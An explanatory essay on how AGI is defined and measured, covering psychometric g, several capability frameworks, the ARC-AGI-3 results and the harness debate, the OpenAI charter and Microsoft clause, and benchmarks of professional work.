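To estimate g, researchers give many people the same set of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component. If there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.4, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5, or 52%, of the variation. It would account for only 20% if the tests were unrelated. *The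 Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for people.

Psychologists have proposed different explanations for why the scores correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and some later psychologists have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests happened to share some of them. In that case g would summarise the scores without causing them, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them to rise. It would still be useful, since g helps to predict school results and job performance, and independently built sets of tests give almost the same g.

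A single number also leaves out a lot. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have built up over time. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly or remembering which name goes with which face. Researchers grouped these abilities by which tests correlate most strongly with each other, so the theory describes how abilities vary together in people.

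### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted CHC theory to machines. They count a system as AGI if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and Gary Marcus. They chose ten domains and gave each 10% of the total, so that a system that meets the standard in all of them scores 100%. In October 2025 they published scores for two of OpenAI's models:

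| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
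| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read a passage quickly; move a mouse pointer | 3% | 3% |
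| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The main gap is long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could take in a very long document, but it did not keep learning from one conversation to the next. Users work around this by adding old notes, or an entire codebase, to the text the model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become too expensive and unreliable for tasks that accumulate weeks of material. They similarly object that search tools can hide how unreliably a model recalls facts on its own.

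Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, went through the other gaps with a journalist soon afterwards in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). They report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o but below the human average of 88.9%. On a set of very specific factual questions, it invented answers more than 30% of the time. They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly all these weaknesses, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough, though perhaps only one on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

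The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which scored 57%, dates from August 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what Astra can do. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed in 2026 that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to benchmark.

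It's also unclear how well people would do. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, which is more than a university degree implies. One sample question asks for what value of *k* the integral of *kxe*<sup>−2*x*</sup> from zero to infinity equals 1, and plenty of well-educated adults could not find the answer, which is 4. The grading also relies on human judgment, so two graders could give the same model somewhat different totals.

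### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's researchers put more emphasis on measuring people. Their 2023 proposal, "Levels of AGI", had already graded systems against skilled adults. As Todd explains it, a system is "competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, expert if it reaches the 90th percentile, and superintelligent if it outperforms everyone. But the proposal didn't specify which tasks to use.

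In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues listed ten faculties that such tasks should cover. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, including a sense of where one is likely to be wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell's group doesn't count speed as a separate faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it.

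Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and their answers should stay private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should have the same instructions and tools as the system.
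3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

For example, a system might outperform 98% of people at reasoning but only 30% at learning. Burnell and colleagues would call its learning a significant weakness because it is below the median. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably cope well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

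So far this is mostly a plan. The paper illustrates the profiles with hypothetical systems and gives no scores for real ones. Good private tests are scarce, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing them. Scores for these five faculties would also be the most informative, since few people now doubt that models can do mathematics.

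### Averages and minimum scores

Even with perfect tests, researchers would have to decide how to combine the results. A system that scored 100% in nine domains and zero in a tenth, long-term memory storage, would get 90% on an equal-weight average but fail if the rule were that it must reach the human median in every domain.

Another system might score 75% in every domain, where the median person scores 70%. It would pass the median rule, although its average is 15 points lower than the first system's. A rule that required eight passes out of ten, like the one Marcus and Brundage use for their list of tasks, would accept both systems. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about which system is AGI.

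Averages make sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An excellent reasoner with a poor memory can sometimes work out again what they have forgotten. But skill at calculus won't help an assistant remember a client's instructions from last month. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem. They use the 90% case as a warning and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If that's right, the average is a strange choice for the headline number.

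Most people would fail the median rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Because of the positive manifold, the real figure must be higher. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, it would be one in 11. Even then, the rule would exclude about nine in ten adults, which is odd for a standard of human-level intelligence. A minimum that nearly everybody reaches would be more reasonable. If 95% of people passed in each faculty, well over half would pass in all ten, and a system with no long-term memory would still fail. But people with severe amnesia or no sight might fail too, and few of us would say that they lack general intelligence. Anyone who proposes a strict minimum has to explain why a missing ability disqualifies a machine but not a person.

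An average can also mislead within a single domain. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that two systems may have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They suggest plotting each system's success rate against task difficulty. A general system would succeed reliably up to some level and then decline cleanly, while a specialised one would have scattered successes. Their formula defines generality as the inverse of the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. On its own, the formula would rate a system that can do only very easy tasks as more general than one that can also do harder ones, so it needs a separate measure of depth.

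### A common factor across models

Researchers can also test for "general intelligence" in the psychometric sense, by checking whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, rather than whether a model has every ability on a list. Krakauer treated each model as a person taking a set of tests, and collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because older models had not been run on the newer benchmarks and developers had stopped reporting scores on the older ones.

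Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. For a closer analysis, Krakauer used the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks covering general knowledge, simple arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component, which he calls G, accounted for 90% of the variation between the models, far more than g usually does in people.

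Part of this is progress, since newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and looked only at how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. After this adjustment, g accounted for 77%. He also compared models from the same period. G accounted for 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise after all taking the same approach of building larger models with more data. This is plausible, but with only seven models in each group, chance may explain much of the difference. For the period after September 2024, he reports 64% on four benchmarks, but from only four models, which is too few for a statistical test. He also could not confirm that a second factor had appeared.

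Krakauer also subtracted G from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative. He concluded that beneath the common factor, models gain in one ability by losing in another. Most of this has a simpler, arithmetic explanation. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to G, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, the others have to be lower. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be close to −0.25, and he found −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and simple arithmetic with programming.

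Krakauer writes that models exhibit general intelligence in strictly psychometric terms. That is true, but it describes a group of models, and we can infer little from it about what any one of them can do. If every model scored zero on long-term memory, the scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything and the memory test would drop out of the analysis. The general factor, g, could account for 90% of the variation on the other tests while every model lacked an ability that almost all people have. The tests may also correlate simply because developers train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, which they preferred to call "achievement".

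### Whether human tests suit machines

Human abilities are a good starting point because people are the only uncontroversial example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent a century learning to test them. But CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and they may vary differently among machines. Hendrycks and colleagues put arithmetic and calculus in one domain. In Krakauer's small sample, after he removed G, simple arithmetic grouped with programming, while competition mathematics grouped with science. If that held up with more models, a single mathematics score would combine two abilities that are fairly separate in machines.

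A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Models can take similar shortcuts if the test questions resemble their training data, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions.

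The opposite mistake is to blame the wrong ability for a failure. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could apparently find the pattern but had trouble seeing the shapes. People with normal eyesight see the shapes easily, so the puzzles are a good test of their reasoning, but for those models they were largely a test of vision.

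Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have useful ones that people lack. They try to avoid the first problem by testing what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about memory. If a system can look up last week's conversation in its notes and use it as well as a person would, Burnell and colleagues would give it credit, while Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a "contortion", a workaround that hides a missing ability. DeepMind's approach seems better for judging human-level performance, provided that the task runs long enough to expose the workaround if it breaks down. A month of work for the same client might be long enough, but a quiz about yesterday's conversation would not be.

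### Astra and the tests already proposed

None of these schemes had produced a score for Astra when the AGI Society compared the model with earlier proposals on 10 September 2026. The society's list begins with Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design, and a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

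Astra's results were uneven and came mostly from newer benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 score, most of these figures don't show how many people Astra would outperform, so they can't be used to fill in a DeepMind profile. Averaging them wouldn't help, because they are on different scales.

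The society also warned against adding together what different systems can do. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. If the proof holds, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra's profile should not include credit for finding it.

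The society's list helps explain why researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI. A chatbot with no body could win the Imitation Game but could not make the coffee, so choosing between those tests means deciding whether general intelligence includes physical skill. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

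## Whether general intelligence requires learning new things efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, separated intelligence from skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Most tests of ability measure what a person or machine can do now. Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure in a machine, because a developer with enough training data, or enough time to write rules by hand, can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a known task. For example, a chess program that can beat every grandmaster may be unable to play draughts.

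### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

Chollet's measure compares three quantities for each task on which a system reaches some required level of skill:

- *D* is the difficulty of generalising. It runs from 0, when practice already supplies the whole solution, to 1, when practice supplies none of it.
- *P* is the relevant prior knowledge, including anything the builders wrote into the system.
- *E* is the relevant information that the system takes in from experience.

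Leaving out some weights, intelligence is the average of *D* / (*P* + *E*) across many tasks.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponent. Each started with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one practised for 90 games and the other for 9,990. If each game supplies one unit of experience and *D* is the same for both, the first scores *D*/100 and the second *D*/10,000. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is 100 times as intelligent on this task. If a programmer had written 9,990 units of strategy into a third system beforehand, it could have reached 60% after only 10 practice games, but it would also score *D*/10,000.

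Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly for a language model, because it depends on the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general method exists for finding that program. Researchers have to approximate the measure with tests on which prior knowledge is little help.

Chollet's own approximation, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few "before" and "after" pairs, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. But the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that developers can now train models to be good at these puzzles too. They can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful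 attempts.

The foundation found a clue that something like this had happened, deliberately or not. It gives models the grids as numbers, and when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it didn't specify which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Skill at the grids also doesn't guarantee skill at learning in other settings. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, an October version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on the foundation's newest test.

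### Games without instructions

The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small turn-based games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, the foundation keeps 55 for its own tests of models, and 55 are for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning.

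The foundation wants to test four components of what it calls agentic intelligence:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information;
- modelling, or working out rules that predict what will happen next;
- goal-setting, or identifying what to aim for without instructions;
- planning and execution, including changing course when a plan fails.

The designers tried to keep prior knowledge out of the games, which contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures and rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that two games were different, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If they found one less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as too similar. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

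The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model in *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to 100%. A model that takes 40 actions where the person took 20 gets 25%, so trying everything at random scores poorly. Later levels count for more. At the launch, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

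People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score covers only part of Chollet's measure. It counts the experience a model needs during a game, but not its earlier training or the time it spends on each move. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because of that practice, as an experienced gamer would.

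There is some evidence of this for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that jump with results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but it doesn't establish how Anthropic trained the model.

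### Astra's two scores

Every leading model scored below 1% in March. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these scores and approximate costs on the games that the foundation keeps for its own tests:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
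| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but it still means Astra learned most levels faster than a typical newcomer. More reasoning usually made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

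The two harnesses differ in what they retain for Astra. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep during a game. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses it, which OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when it tested the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. At that time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access only to its recent moves and brief notes about them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

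Press accounts have often misreported this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes Astra's score to "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes a change in memory, not in the prompt's wording. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

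Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's July test with much the same memory settings. That test used the public games, which seem to be easier, since Sol's official score was higher on them. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must therefore come from the model.

Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's results page lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports scores on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3%. So which of the two is better at learning new games depends on the harness.

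### Whether generality belongs to the model or the system

Burnell and colleagues have practical reasons for testing the whole system, and they also compare it to the brain, which has specialised parts with different functions. We credit a person with what those parts achieve together, and don't try to find the one part that is really intelligent.

Their worry about calculators applies when a tool does what a test is meant to measure. For example, a system that looks up historical dates online shows that it can search, not that it can remember. The adapter seems the fairer way to test Astra under their rule that people and systems should have the same tools, because it lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players could.

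Based on Chollet's measure, one way to tell acceptable help from cheating is to count whatever the harness contributes as prior knowledge. The adapter preserves reasoning that Astra produced during the game, so that reasoning isn't prior knowledge. A harness full of human advice about a particular game adds a great deal of prior knowledge. With a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

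Chollet takes nearly the same position. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

Some harnesses are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, two Claude models that had done poorly on their own scored about 99% on the public games with this harness, with no change to the models. The researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which raised the scores somewhat. The harness supplies a human idea about how to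 discover rules, though not the rules of any game. Two months later, ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar without that harness, writing game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

Generality is therefore best understood as a property of the whole system, provided the harness would work equally well on tasks its designers never thought of. Astra with its adapter seems to meet that condition for these games. A claim about the model alone is harder to make precise, because a model without a harness can't keep a record of its moves.

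### Whether ARC Prize is moving the goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" but, in the same post, declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small sample of those skills. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, a combination found in very few jobs.

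Replies like this annoy people who think that AI researchers keep moving the goalposts. Musser recalls that when machines beat people at chess and then Go, the field redrew the boundary between humans and machines each time to keep them apart. ARC Prize seems clearly open to the same criticism, since it is on its third test, with a fourth on the way, and its paper calls the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target".

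The charge mostly fails. When it launched the test, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and no leading model could reach 1% at the time. It also kept the same definition when Astra succeeded. A test can be strong evidence in one direction only. For example, a driving test that covers only reversing can identify incompetent drivers without showing that those who pass are safe on a motorway. Failure at games that untrained people can learn in minutes was good evidence that models lacked something. Astra's success removes that evidence without showing that nothing else is missing.

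If every success only led to another test, no result could satisfy the definition, so ARC Prize needs a stopping rule. Chollet offered one in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. He said that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule is fair because anyone can try to devise such a task.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may not follow Chollet's rule. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do these tasks in an afternoon, the rule still holds. If the tasks need originality that few people ever show, failing them may only mean that a model is not a genius, and the test really will have raised the standard for general intelligence.

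### Data hunger

Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, complains instead that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet, or use vast computing power for even a simple query. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would get through about 220 million words, which is tens of thousands of times less text.

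Chollet's measure counts all training data relevant to the task against a system. Knowing the plots of ten thousand novels wouldn't help in a game of coloured squares, but practice on similar games would, and we can't tell from the action counts how much of that practice Astra had. People also bring prior abilities and experience to the game. Evolution has equipped them to notice objects and other creatures, and by adulthood they have spent many years seeing and handling things.

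We could also treat training as part of building the system, and measure how well the finished system learns. This seems reasonable if the question is whether Astra has general intelligence now, and by that measure it learns some new things very efficiently. Bach's point is stronger as a criticism of how companies build models. He also sets the standard above the human level by imagining a system that has read far less than us and learns much better. A system could fall well short of that and still be as general as a person.

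Astra is also expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses per game is worth less than a tenth of a cent. A fairer comparison would include wages, but its testers spent only about ten minutes on each game, or $10 worth of time at $60 an hour. Astra needed fewer moves than most people, but cost far more. That would matter to an employer, but it doesn't make Astra less intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his idea of efficiency is about information.

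### Learning after training

A person who learns one of these games can usually still play it days later. Developers usually fix the numbers inside a language model when training ends, and after that it learns only from the text in its current session. When Astra works out the rules of a game, those numbers don't change, and it has to start from scratch in the next session unless the harness saves a record.

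Burnell and colleagues say that many current systems still learn only in these two ways. They think a truly robust system should keep acquiring knowledge and skills and retain them, which researchers call continual learning.

Engineers have made progress on two substitutes, better external memory and test-time training. Alexis Fox and co-authors used external memory to win first place for papers in this year's ARC Prize. They gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights on the examples in a puzzle before answering. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024, compared with roughly 20% for the winner of the first contest in 2020. But it adapts a system to a single kind of puzzle. Learning for months is harder, because training on new material can damage what a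 model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of continual learning. Each game is designed to be solvable in about 20 minutes and to differ from the others, so a system doesn't need to remember earlier games.

Saved notes may be enough for facts, such as which suppliers a client refuses to use. They seem less promising for skills that people acquire through long practice, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that an engine is about to fail. Chollet's definition includes such skills because it covers anything a person can learn, so the lack of continual learning is a more serious objection than the need for large amounts of training data. A good test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for several months, compare its improvement with a new employee's, and check that it could still do everything it could do on its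 first day.

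## Definitions of AGI by economic value

The best-known definition of AGI judges machines much as employers judge new employees, by whether they can do the job. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sounds more practical than a list of mental faculties, but almost every word in it can reasonably be read in more than one way.

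### What the charter's words require

Because the charter uses the plural "systems", a collection of narrow programs seems to qualify as AGI. If a company built 500 programs, each for a different job, and together they outperformed people at most work, they would seem to meet the definition even though none of them could do a second job. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI using the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which fits the word "general" better.

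Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains "highly autonomous" as able to work without a person directing every action. This leaves open whether a system may still need someone to choose its tasks, answer its questions along the way or check the result. Human employees usually need all three, so requiring complete independence would be too strict. A fairer standard is the amount of supervision an experienced person needs in the same job.

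"Outperform humans" presumably means outperform the people who do the work for pay, since the average adult would do a tax accountant's job badly. But the charter doesn't specify whether a system has to beat the typical accountant or the best one, or whether it has to do so on quality, speed or cost. It also doesn't specify what tools the accountant may use, which matters because a model that beats an unaided accountant may do worse than one who uses the same model.

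OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work from its definition of AGI. Nursing, cooking and bricklaying are economically valuable, and a language model without a robot can't do any of them. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as doing most "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better, which is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and only requires AI to match humans. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

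### Counting tasks, jobs or wages

"Most" is the hardest word to interpret, because the answer depends on what we count. Imagine an engineering firm with eight employees, each paid $6,000 a month, and a system that outperforms them at two of their four kinds of work:

| Work | Tasks a month | Pay per task | Total pay | System does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine queries | 600 | $10 | $6,000 | Yes |
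| Drafting reports | 300 | $40 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Approving designs | 40 | $300 | $12,000 | No |
| Inspecting building sites | 60 | $300 | $18,000 | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **$48,000** | |

The system outperforms people at 900 of the 1,000 tasks, or 90%, so it passes if we count tasks. Those tasks account for only $18,000 of the $48,000 in wages, or 37.5%, so it fails if we count wages. If we leave out site inspections because they are physical, its share rises to $18,000 of $30,000, or 60%, and it passes by wages too. If all eight employees do some of everything, it can't take over any whole job.

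The list of work also needs a date. Once the system takes over the queries and reports, their price may fall almost to zero, and nearly all the remaining pay will go to work that people still do better. The system would then seem to fall short of the definition because the work it does well no longer pays much. Using wages from before it arrived would avoid this, but the charter doesn't specify a year.

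### The Microsoft clause

This vagueness became a commercial problem when OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft came to depend on whether OpenAI had attained AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later explained that its board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. This gave OpenAI a clear financial interest in a low threshold for AGI and Microsoft an interest in a high one, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

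In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more measurable definition of AGI the year before. According to documents it had seen, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. But profit depends on what competitors charge, so a system that would count as AGI if OpenAI had no rivals might not count if it had several.

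The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. As late as February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition had not changed.

The trigger ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms Microsoft (2026) published that day, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The statement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had ended. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive,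 Sam Altman, published new principles at about the same time, with less emphasis on a future AGI than in the company's charter.

### Benchmarks of professional work

One obvious way to apply the charter's standard is to test models on paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They built tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts then judged the quality of each model's output. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform at or above expert level on well-specified tasks.

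"Well-specified" is an important qualification because clients rarely define their work so clearly. A consultant may spend the first week of a project finding out what the client wants. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, notes that graders judged 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks to be well-specified. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out. The company now has an internal second version of the benchmark with longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra, but it gives no starting score, so we can't tell how either model compares with a professional.

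XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether a model can do long office tasks on a computer. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading messy receipts, noticing an email that arrives halfway through and changes the situation, and asking the user about an inconsistency. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. The models were good at individual steps but failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

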